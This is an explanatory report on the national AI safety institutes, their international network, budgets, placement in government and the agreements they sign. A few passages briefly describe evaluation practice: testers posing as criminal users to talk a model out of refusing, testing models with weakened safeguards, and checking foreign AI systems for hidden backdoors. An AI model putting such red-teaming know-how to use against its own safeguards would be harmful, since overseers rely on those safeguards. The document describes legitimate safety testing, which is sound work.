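# Why National AI Safety Institutes Struggle to Coordinate Across Countries

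## The institutes and their international network

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments have since set one up or begun to. Ten of these bodies, from nine countries and the European Union, belong to an international group (the Network) that has met six times since November 2024. The institutes' names differ and sometimes change. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (the UK institute) in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US centre) in June 2025.

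### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, not for AI policy in general. None had regulatory powers, so they could not order a company to hand over a model or keep a dangerous one off the market. Such institutes do research, help to write standards, and work with companies and other governments, and most of this work revolves around testing models. The exception is the EU AI Office, the European Commission office that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It is a regulator, but it also has a safety unit and represents the EU among the institutes.

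The institutes are small and differ widely in size. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) put the institute's own staff at about 30, including part-timers, compared with about 60 at the US centre, 60 at the EU AI Office and 200 at the UK institute. The report also said that every country builds its institute differently and that these differences make coordination harder. It outlined the arrangements in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Commission and Japan, but described no case in which the differences had obstructed joint work.

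An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model would help a criminal break into a company's computers. The testers first decide what to measure, such as the ability to find security flaws in business software. They collect a hundred programs, each with a flaw they know about, and keep the answers private so that the model cannot have learned them in training. They ask the model to find the flaws, and a second language model marks the replies. The model being tested finds 20. The testers then reword their prompts, give the model better tools and let it try each program several times, and it finds 45.

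This extra effort is elicitation, the attempt to bring out a model's best performance. Both scores in the example are accurate, but 45 is the better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that evaluators who neglect elicitation may seriously underestimate a model. Evaluators can also overestimate a model by tuning their methods too closely to one test. The guide recommends comparing a model's score with a reference point, such as the score of skilled people on the same tasks, because a score alone is little evidence of how dangerous the model is.

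Finding flaws takes skill. To test a model's safeguards, the institute would pose as a user with plainly criminal aims and try to talk the model out of refusing.

Elicitation matters for international work because two institutes could report scores of 20 and 45 for the same model without either having made a mistake. Neither could interpret the other's score without knowing how the other ran the test.

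Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it. A developer that learns of a weak safeguard at this stage can repair it before the public has access. A repair after release comes late, and if the developer has published the model's weights (its numerical parameters), anyone who downloaded them can keep using the old version. But an unreleased model is on the developer's computers, so an institute without regulatory powers can test it only if the developer agrees and, as British officials learned in 2026, no other government prevents it.

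### From Bletchley to Seoul

The model for these institutes came from Britain. According to Araujo and colleagues, the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute. It announced the institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the US government also announced one. TIME reported that both governments wanted the technical capacity to judge the safety of the most advanced models for themselves. Japan followed with its own institute in February 2024.

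Cooperation among the new bodies became a stated aim at the next summit, where ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) on 21 May 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They listed steps they might take, including sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents, creating evaluations together and promoting international standards. They described developing a network only as a "shared ambition". The UK government's press release of the same day was stronger, describing nations as committed to launching one. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, announced that her department and its institute would help launch it.

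The network launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. This list differed slightly from the list of signatories in Seoul. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) counted Germany and Italy as potential members because they had signed in Seoul, but neither joined. Kenya joined without having signed.

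The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the meeting, and the US centre became the first chair. According to a November 2024 fact sheet from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses the US centre, the members had adopted a mission statement and a joint statement on how to assess risks, and had completed a first joint test. They had also agreed on a research agenda for synthetic content (AI-generated images, sound and text), and governments and philanthropies had pledged more than $11 million towards it. Slides from Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, show the work divided into three tracks: synthetic content, testing and risk assessment.

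The Network held its second meeting in Paris in February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit. According to Korea AISI, it then had no settled leadership until July. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the American institute, had resigned and left the chair vacant. At their third meeting, in Vancouver, members elected Oliver Ilott, the director of the UK institute, as chair, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. There they also released reports on two more joint tests.

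The fourth meeting took place in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government attributed the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) announced the UK's new role as Network Coordinator.

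In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions about evaluation. The UK institute (AISI) sets them out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026). The members met for the fifth time that month at the India AI Impact Summit, where the heads of the institutes discussed how the Network should run in future.

By then, the two governments that had led the Network described its purpose differently. The British institute wrote that shared ways of understanding AI systems would build trust and help people adopt AI. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre credited itself with founding the Network and promised to keep advocating for American interests within it. It wanted technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values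 and "counter authoritarian influence". These aims can coexist in a group that writes technical guidance, but they would be harder to reconcile if the group had to decide who may test a model.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they had just completed their first joint guidance document, on evaluations that a computer can grade, and planned to address AI agents next. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each published an essay on one of February's open questions. The network still had the same ten members as in 2024.

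### What the members promised

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' short founding text, its *Mission statement* (2024), describes the Network as "intended to be a forum" for technical expertise and names four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The members plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results. For testing, they plan to work towards common best practices, which "may include" joint exercises and the exchange of results from domestic evaluations. For guidance, they plan to develop shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results. They also plan to offer information and tools to countries at all levels of development.

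All four promises begin with "We plan" and include the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members also limit the whole programme to what is "in line with our mandates". A member could decline to share a result or skip a joint test without violating the text.

The statement also provides for no secretariat, budget or voting, and it imposes no binding duties. It sets no deadlines, no procedure for admitting a member or replacing a chair, and no rules for handling confidential information or obtaining models from developers. According to NIST, members had yet to discuss governance, structure and the frequency of meetings when the Network launched. Later accounts by the British, American and Japanese institutes describe the coordinator's role and a series of meetings, but mention no secretariat, common fund or voting rule. The members seem to have some way of choosing a leader,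 since they elected Ilott, but the months without a chair suggest that they had no ready procedure for replacing one.

The Network never held the $11 million pledged in San Francisco. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years to research under its own institute's programme, and Australia pledged A$2.2 million a year through its national science agency. The American share, $3.8 million, was to go through the US foreign aid agency. The rest came from private funders, including $3 million from the Knight Foundation. Each donor kept control of its own money, so a government that changed its policy could withdraw its share.

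The text is loose partly because most of the signatories were technical bodies with no power over companies, and they could hardly promise one another access or decisions that their governments had not authorized them to deliver. The looser wording also helped the members reach agreement within six months of the Seoul summit and keep all ten in the Network through a change of government in Washington and a change of name. The drawback is that the Network can ask its members to do something but cannot require it.

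### Five forms of coordination

Coordination between institutes covers at least five activities: signing agreements, getting access to models, sharing findings, running joint tests and agreeing on methods. Each requires different things from the governments involved, and institutes often manage one while failing at another.

Agreements between institutes are usually memorandums of understanding, written arrangements that normally create no legal obligations. The Canadian and South Korean institutes signed one in July 2026. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026), the two will exchange information on risks, tools and evaluations, support common standards, and consult regularly. The announcement doesn't name any models they will test or set any deadlines.

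Getting models means getting access to them, ideally before release, from developers that are often in another country. Sharing findings means telling another institute what a test revealed, perhaps in enough detail to repeat it. That detail can be dangerous. The Canadian institute's July 2026 essay argues for as much openness as possible but supports withholding, for example, test questions about biological weapons and successful methods for defeating safeguards.

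In a joint test, institutes examine the same model under a common plan. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first one in 2024, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could already download. The institutes therefore needed no privileged access, and the exercise could not show whether they could share an unreleased model.

To agree on methods, the institutes must settle how to design, run and report a test so that results from different countries are comparable. They ran their first joint testing exercise about twenty months before they issued joint guidance on methods, and learned from it, among other things, that small differences in procedure can change the results.

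Events in the autumn of 2026 show that one of these activities can be disrupted while others continue. In July the British and American institutes were both in the group that completed the Network's guidance. By September the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure, according to a Bloomberg report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (2026). The UK institute, the Network's coordinator and its largest member by the Japanese count, stood to lose early access to the models it most wanted to test. Washington had reversed the decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Meanwhile, on 8 and 9 October, the Japanese and South Korean institutes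 held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*.

A signed agreement with an AI company does not guarantee that an institute will test its models. The Japan AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. Five months later, it was still planning to start building an environment for independent evaluation of AI, and it wrote that Japan needed to explore cooperation with companies on safety assessments.

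## Where each government places its institute and what powers it gives it

An institute's place in government affects who sets its priorities, who funds it and which other parts of government it must consult before making commitments abroad. Several Network members put their institute in or under a ministry for science, industry or digital affairs. The United States chose a standards agency, France divided the work among four existing bodies, and the European Union assigned it to a regulator. In July 2026, Britain moved its institute from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

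The institutes differ less in their legal powers. The Centre for Future Generations' 2024 comparison, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, identified the EU AI Office as the only institute with regulatory powers. The institutes that South Korea and Australia have since opened cannot compel companies either.

| Member | Home in government | Power to compel companies | Money | Staff | Other bodies with a leading role |
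|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None | — | — | Australian Signals Directorate (cyber security) |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | C$50m over five years from 2024 | — | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| European Union | DG Connect, the Commission's digital department | Yes, under the AI Act | €46.5m to set up (2024) | About 60 | ENISA (cyber security) |
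| France | Shared: prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | None | Unclear in 2024 | — | ANSSI (cyber security), LNE (measurement) |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, with ten ministries and agencies | None | Unclear in 2024 | About 30 | Foreign ministry (diplomacy) |
| Kenya | — | None known | — | — | — |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, under the media and communications authority | None | S$50m to set up (2022) | — | Cyber Security Agency |
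| South Korea | ETRI, a research institute under the science ministry | None | — | — | Agency for Technology and Standards |
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | None | About £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | 100 to 200 | National Cyber Security Centre |
| United States | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None | $10m a year from Congress; about $15m with a loan | About 60 | State Department (diplomacy), a White House task force (security) |

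A dash marks a missing entry. The Japanese institute supplied the staff numbers for the EU, Japan and the United States, and the higher figure for Britain. The money figures for Canada, the EU and Singapore come from the Centre for Future Generations. They show what governments set aside at the start, which may differ from what they spend now. Kenya's row is nearly empty. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) counts Kenya among the countries that have established an institute, but Araujo and colleagues did not include it in their 2024 overview.

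### Britain: a team inside a ministry

Until July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute belonged to the science ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and described itself as a research organisation within it. It was probably one of the ministry's own teams rather than a separate agency. On 14 July 2026 DSIT (2026) published a list of the public bodies for which its top official answered to Parliament, which includes the national weather service and the national research funder but not the institute.

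Ministers can set up a team inside a ministry without legislation, and can quickly change its budget, tasks or leadership. This let Britain move quickly. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the taskforce that became the institute published its first progress report 81 days after the government announced who would lead it. By then it had hired researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI.

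Such a team is also easy to move. Eight days after DSIT published its list, Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out where the ministry's work would go. Science went to an enlarged business department and digital services to the culture ministry. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the institute. Burnham also created an AI taskforce in his own office. Only thirteen months earlier, the government had moved responsibility for cyber security from the Cabinet Office to DSIT.

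The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, but Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* The institute's minister, Kanishka Narayan, kept the AI portfolio and gained a seat at cabinet meetings. He now works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department, so the institute still has a link to the part of government that promotes industry.

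Because the institute has no legal power over companies, much of its influence comes from its connections. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, it has more influence within its government than the US centre has within its own. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Adam Beaumont, its interim director since September 2025, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer. He replaced Oliver Ilott, who had become the interim director general for AI at DSIT, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

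Transformer also reported that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic issued with their 2026 models listed several weaknesses that the UK institute had found and none that the US centre had found. This comparison is weak because the US centre may have reported its findings privately. The UK institute also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express.

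### The United States: a centre inside a standards agency

By November 2026 the US centre was still housed in NIST but had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also evaluates AI systems from rival countries, including for hidden backdoors that would let an outsider control them. Unlike the British institute, the centre is part of an agency, NIST, that writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards, so it can take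 what it learns from testing straight to the people who work on standards.

The centre's access to models depends on the developers' consent. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, which let testers measure a model's abilities without first having to get around its refusals. But as Transformer pointed out, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to act on the centre's findings.

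A standards agency also lacks some of the knowledge these tests require. If a model answers a question about nuclear materials, a computer scientist at NIST may be unable to tell whether the answer is harmless textbook physics or something a weapons programme could use. Specialists at the Department of Energy's laboratories could tell, but they work for another department.

The centre's solution is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it has chaired since November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, four other parts of government joined at the start. The Pentagon sent its digital and AI office and the NSA, its signals intelligence agency. The Energy Department brought in ten national laboratories, and Homeland Security's team included the agency that protects civilian networks. The National Institutes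 of Health, which funds and conducts medical research, also joined.

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They contribute specialists and equipment, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and simulated attacks on models. Evaluators from across government can also join the tests the centre arranges with developers.

TRAINS gives a small centre access to expertise it could never afford to hire, but it complicates work with foreign institutes. If an evaluation relies on the Energy Department's knowledge of nuclear weapons, the centre will probably need that department's consent before sharing the details with them.

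Other parts of the US government also have authority over AI security. In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new White House task force on AI, which had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). A month later, two former officials said the government had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The centre then had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. A foreign institute looking for the American official in charge of AI testing could therefore reasonably have tried NIST, the Commerce Secretary's office or the White House.

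### Budgets and staff in London and Washington

The UK institute has much more funding than the US centre. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the UK institute had almost six times as much, and the Associated Press wrote in November that the US centre received about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. The two figures are compatible because they are based on different counts of US funding.

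Congress gave the US centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press used the same figure. Transformer put the total at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the centre is spreading over two years. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also put the operating budget at $15 million. In budget slides from June 2026, NIST put the centre's funding at $11 million.

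The British figures look even less consistent, mainly because several of them cover more than one year. The Centre for Future Generations reported an initial investment of £100 million. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, reported another £240 million in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. At that rate, £240 million would last about three and a half years. The £100 million and £240 million add up to £340 million, close to the £360 million in total government backing that the New York Times reported in May.

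The ministry divided its 2026–27 budget into broad areas such as research funding and broadband, with no separate line for the institute (DSIT, 2026).

The annual figure of £66 million, about $88 million at the New York Times's exchange rate, is the right one to compare with American spending.

| American budget | What it counts | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | Money from Congress in fiscal 2026 | 8.8 |
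| $11m | Figure in NIST's June 2026 slides | 8.0 |
| $15m | Money from Congress and half of the loan | 5.9 |

A ratio of about six is the best estimate for 2026, since it includes all the funding the US centre is known to have available this year. The ratio could fall to about three if Congress approves the $28 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal 2027. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reported that Britain promised its institute an additional £120 million in October 2026. If the government spread this over four years, the institute's annual budget would rise to about £96 million.

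The gap in staff is smaller than the gap in funding. The Japanese count of 200 people at the UK institute and 60 at the US centre fits Transformer's estimate of more than three to one. The New York Times reported about 100 people at the UK institute in May 2026. That figure might cover only technical staff, though the newspaper described them simply as employees. If the UK institute has 200 staff, it has about $440,000 a year for each person, compared with $250,000 at the US centre. The difference can pay for computing power, outside research and higher salaries.

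Both institutes compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more. The UK institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in July 2026 that government struggles to recruit people who can test models. NIST also requires its employees, including those at the US centre, to be American citizens. The UK institute recruits more widely. Xander Davies, an American who chose London over San Francisco, leads its team that attacks models' safeguards.

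Reliable funding also matters for joint work. Congress sets the US centre's budget each year, while the British government plans several years at a time, so a British director can more safely promise a partner a three-year project. The Institute for Progress estimated that the US centre would need at least $84 million a year, roughly what Britain already spends, to carry out all its tasks under the US government's AI plan. But the leading developers are in the United States, and the UK institute needs their models to make full use of its money.

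### Japan and France: institutes that several bodies share

Japan placed its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry. Ten ministries and agencies take part, including those responsible for foreign affairs, defence, science, communications and the police. Because of this shared structure, two surveys from 2024 name different host bodies. The Centre for Future Generations names the Promotion Agency, which provides the office, while Araujo and colleagues name the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, a cabinet-level body that coordinates policy across ministries.

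Sharing an institute keeps the foreign and defence ministries informed from the start, so they are less likely to object late to a plan for work abroad. But the institute also has more people to consult, and only about three staff for each ministry and agency involved.

In July 2024 France's national computer science institute, Inria, and its national laboratory for measurement and testing, LNE, opened a joint AI evaluation centre. In January 2025 the government created the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which brings Inria and LNE together with ANSSI, the cyber security agency, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security directs INESIA jointly with the economy ministry. INESIA is not a separate legal entity, and its experts remain in their existing organisations.

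For a foreign partner, the right French expert therefore depends on the question. ANSSI knows about cyberattacks and LNE about measurement, so a joint project on how to measure a model's hacking skills would need both, and perhaps the approval of the two offices that direct INESIA.

Singapore and South Korea also used existing research organisations, but each chose only one. Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, which had been running since 2022. South Korea put its institute in ETRI, a large electronics research institute. Existing organisations already have staff and procedures, but they also have other duties. The Centre for Future Generations expected newly created institutes to move faster, but noted that Singapore had tested a leading model for weaknesses by 2024.

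### The EU AI Office: an institute that is also a regulator

The European Commission created the AI Office to apply the AI Act and gave it the role of a safety institute only later. Under the Act, every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must document how the model works, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

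These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, so by December 2026 it had held its enforcement powers for four months. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

The Commission normally begins by asking a company for documents and information. If these do not show whether the company has complied, or if the AI Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the company's programming interface or by other means. Depending on the results, the Commission can require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual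 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

The British, American and Japanese institutes have no comparable powers. If a developer refuses a request, they can only ask again or turn to another part of government. But the Commission's powers cover models on the EU market and give the AI Office no clear right to test a model that a company is still developing in California or has released only to selected American customers. In June 2026, before the powers took effect, The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reported that the EU was still trying to obtain leading models for cyber security tests. It found no official confirmation of successful cooperation with Anthropic or OpenAI.

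The Centre for Future Generations doubted in 2024 that one office could do both jobs well, because companies might share less information with an evaluator that can also punish them. The office had also been slow to hire. More than 104 days after its launch, it had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist, while the US centre had taken 74 days to appoint its head of AI safety. The think tank suggested leaving the scientific work to a new institution. Its evidence on hiring covers only the office's first months, and by the Japanese count the office now has as many staff as the US centre. The concern about trust is stronger now that the Commission can impose fines.

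### Germany, India and China

In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to create an institute. The institute will analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models, work with similar bodies abroad and develop common standards. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants it to follow the British model as closely as possible, with salaries above normal public-sector pay.

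In September, Wählisch reported that Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were still competing to host the institute. Bitkom wanted it to concentrate on threats to national security and technological independence, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted it to also cover privacy, employment and healthcare. The government still had to decide who would act on a serious finding. Candidates included the federal cyber security office, the Federal Network Agency and the EU AI Office. Wählisch warned that without a set procedure for acting on findings, the institute could produce excellent research that has no effect.

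India announced its institute in January 2025. The electronics and IT ministry is to be the hub, with companies and research institutions across the country as the spokes. This structure could draw on expertise in India's languages and industries. Foreign institutes would still need someone at the hub who can speak for the whole institute, but the post of director was vacant in May 2026, when the ministry advertised it. Rudra Chaudhuri, writing in Hindustan Times around the beginning of October, argued that India still could not test models for itself and urged the government to get the institute running.

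China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of institutions that appeared publicly around the Paris summit in February 2025. Its participants include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under China's industry ministry. It is separate from the Chinese AI Safety Network of 2024, in which Araujo and colleagues saw little government involvement. The association represents Chinese experts in discussions abroad, and foreign institutes can reach leading Chinese researchers through it. But universities and laboratories cannot make commitments on the Chinese government's behalf, so a binding promise would have to come from a ministry.

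### How placement affects work abroad

The US centre and the EU AI Office have instructions that could bring them into conflict. NIST expects the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. The AI Office regulates the leading American developers when they offer their models in Europe. The two can still compare testing methods, but the centre would have more difficulty sharing a finding that might help the Commission fine an American company.

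Such instructions are unsurprising, since the centre is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. But the centre was in the same department under President Biden, when the department's leaders helped to found the Network. The priorities of the government in office therefore seem to matter at least as much as the choice of department.

British experience suggests the same. In May 2026, while the institute was still in the science ministry, Narayan signed a memorandum of understanding with Australia's assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. According to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes would share information on AI capabilities and research findings, and might exchange staff. In October, after the move, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* described similar plans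 with Canada, but added the use of "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Membership of the alliance probably matters more than the institute's department. The institute's new position near the prime minister might have encouraged this addition, but Britain and Canada had already used the alliance's cyber security partnership to issue a joint call for action on AI risks in June, before the move. Four Network members belong to the alliance and can use its channels for secret material. France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU need other arrangements.

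Placement more directly affects whom an institute must consult. Governments often settle a common position through an interagency process, in which several departments review a proposal and can object to it. The US centre coordinates its evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The Japanese institute answers to ministries with different interests, while two offices direct INESIA and four bodies participate in it. Each additional participant can improve a plan or delay it, though it is unclear how often delays occur.

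An institute's official counterpart may also lack the authority to solve a problem. In September 2025 Britain and the United States promised to strengthen the partnership between the UK institute and the US centre. A year later, the White House requested that new models be withheld from British testers, according to reports cited in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan said conversations with the US government had made him confident that testing could continue. The US centre's technical staff could support the British case, but they had no power to overrule the White House.

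Germany's new institute will have a similar difficulty within Europe. It could become the natural partner for research on a dangerous model, but only the Commission could use the AI Act to make the developer fix the model. A foreign institute with an urgent finding might need to contact both the German institute and the Commission.

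## Who can negotiate and sign for a country

The director of an AI safety institute can usually agree with a foreign counterpart to hold a workshop or run the same test on a public model. But directors can rarely promise how their governments will act, because others control most of what such a promise would cover. Developers hold the unreleased models, intelligence agencies hold some of the most sensitive findings, and legislatures approve the funding. Some institutes, including the British and French ones, are also not separate legal entities.

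Departments therefore tend to sign instead of institutes. The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) is a rare example with a public text. The parties are the two countries' industry departments, not their institutes. Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary, signed for the Australian department. A director-general signed for the Canadian department on behalf of Alexandra Dostal, a senior official there who was also the executive director of the Canadian institute.

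### Treaties and memorandums of understanding

A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. A government that ignores a memorandum of understanding may lose goodwill, but it normally does not break international law.

Under the US federal regulations in *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (eCFR, 2023), State Department lawyers decide whether a document is a binding international agreement by looking at its substance rather than its title. They consider whether the parties intend to be legally bound, whether the subject is significant, and whether the promises are precise enough to judge if the parties have kept them. An agreement that an agency signs in its own name can still count as binding. The examples of significant subjects include continuing scientific cooperation with an exchange of information, which fairly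 describes what AI safety institutes do together. Their agreements stay non-binding mainly because the governments intend them to and word them accordingly.

Suppose a draft agreement says, "Each institute shall give the other the full results of every evaluation within 30 days." A lawyer could easily tell whether an institute had complied. If the draft instead says, "The institutes intend to share information in accordance with national law", it sets no deadline and doesn't require either institute to hand over any particular result. The second version is much easier to sign, but it leaves a disappointed partner with much less basis for complaint.

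Countries can interpret the same verb differently. British drafters conventionally write "shall" in treaties and "will" in memorandums. In guidance from the 2000s, the US State Department warned that "will" can express a binding commitment for the United States, and recommended avoiding it in non-binding texts. Australia and Canada used "will" repeatedly in their memorandum, but added a clause stating that the memorandum created no legally binding rights or obligations.

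### Who may approve each kind

| | Binding agreement | Non-binding memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present for a treaty; the State Department must clear other binding agreements | The department concerned, consulting the State Department "as appropriate" |
| United Kingdom | The Foreign Secretary, normally with a period of scrutiny in Parliament before ratification | Any department |
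| European Union | The Council, in many cases with the European Parliament's consent | The Commission, with the Council's prior approval at least where signing involves a policy choice |

In American law, only agreements that go to the Senate are called "treaties". The president can make other binding agreements on the basis of an earlier treaty, a statute or the president's own constitutional powers. The US State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) sets out the Circular 175 procedure, which officials follow for all of these agreements. An official first asks in writing for authority to negotiate. The State Department's lawyers, its congressional office and any other department with a substantial interest review the request. The official must also request permission to sign, either at the start or once a text exists.

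For an agreement about AI testing, the agencies with a "substantial interest" could include the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, and each could ask for changes. The State Department aims to finish its own consultation within 30 days in most cases, but that period begins only when the agency proposing the agreement has supplied a draft or summary, the legal basis and any budget details.

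A non-binding text avoids most of this, but the State Department may still have to report it to Congress. Since a change in the law in 2022, the department must send Congress any non-binding text that could significantly affect US foreign policy, and any other that senior members of the two foreign affairs committees request. Texts made under the authority of the Pentagon, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt. A memorandum that the US centre makes through the Commerce Department is not, so it may have to go to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department justified every non-binding text it reported up to October 2025 by the president's general authority to represent the country abroad, so none needed a specific law.

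Britain has an even looser system for memorandums. In an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Treaties* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Seema Malhotra said that any department can negotiate one and that the Foreign Office keeps no central list. Departments may need to inform Parliament, for example through a written statement, when a memorandum raises a question of public importance. For treaties, the Foreign Secretary is responsible for concluding them, and the government must normally lay them before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. The science ministry, and now the Cabinet Office, can therefore make memorandums for the UK institute quickly, but outsiders cannot reliably count them.

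### The European Union and the Swiss memorandum

The European Commission has less freedom than a British department to sign international texts, even non-binding ones. The leading case, *Council v Commission* (C-660/13), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2016, arose from Swiss payments to poorer EU countries. Switzerland had agreed to the payments in a 2006 memorandum, in exchange for access to the enlarged EU market. When Croatia joined the EU, the Commission negotiated an addendum under which Switzerland would offer Croatia 45 million Swiss francs. The Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, had invited the Commission to negotiate, but two members of the Commission signed the addendum in November 2013 without the Council's approval.

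The Council sued the Commission, and ten member states, including France and the United Kingdom, intervened on the Council's side. Everyone agreed that the addendum was non-binding. The Commission argued that it represents the Union abroad and had only carried out a position the Council had already taken. The Court ruled that deciding whether the final text still served the Union's interests was policy-making, which belongs to the Council, and that this decision could not be made before the text had been negotiated. It annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a new decision replaced it, to avoid damaging relations with Switzerland.

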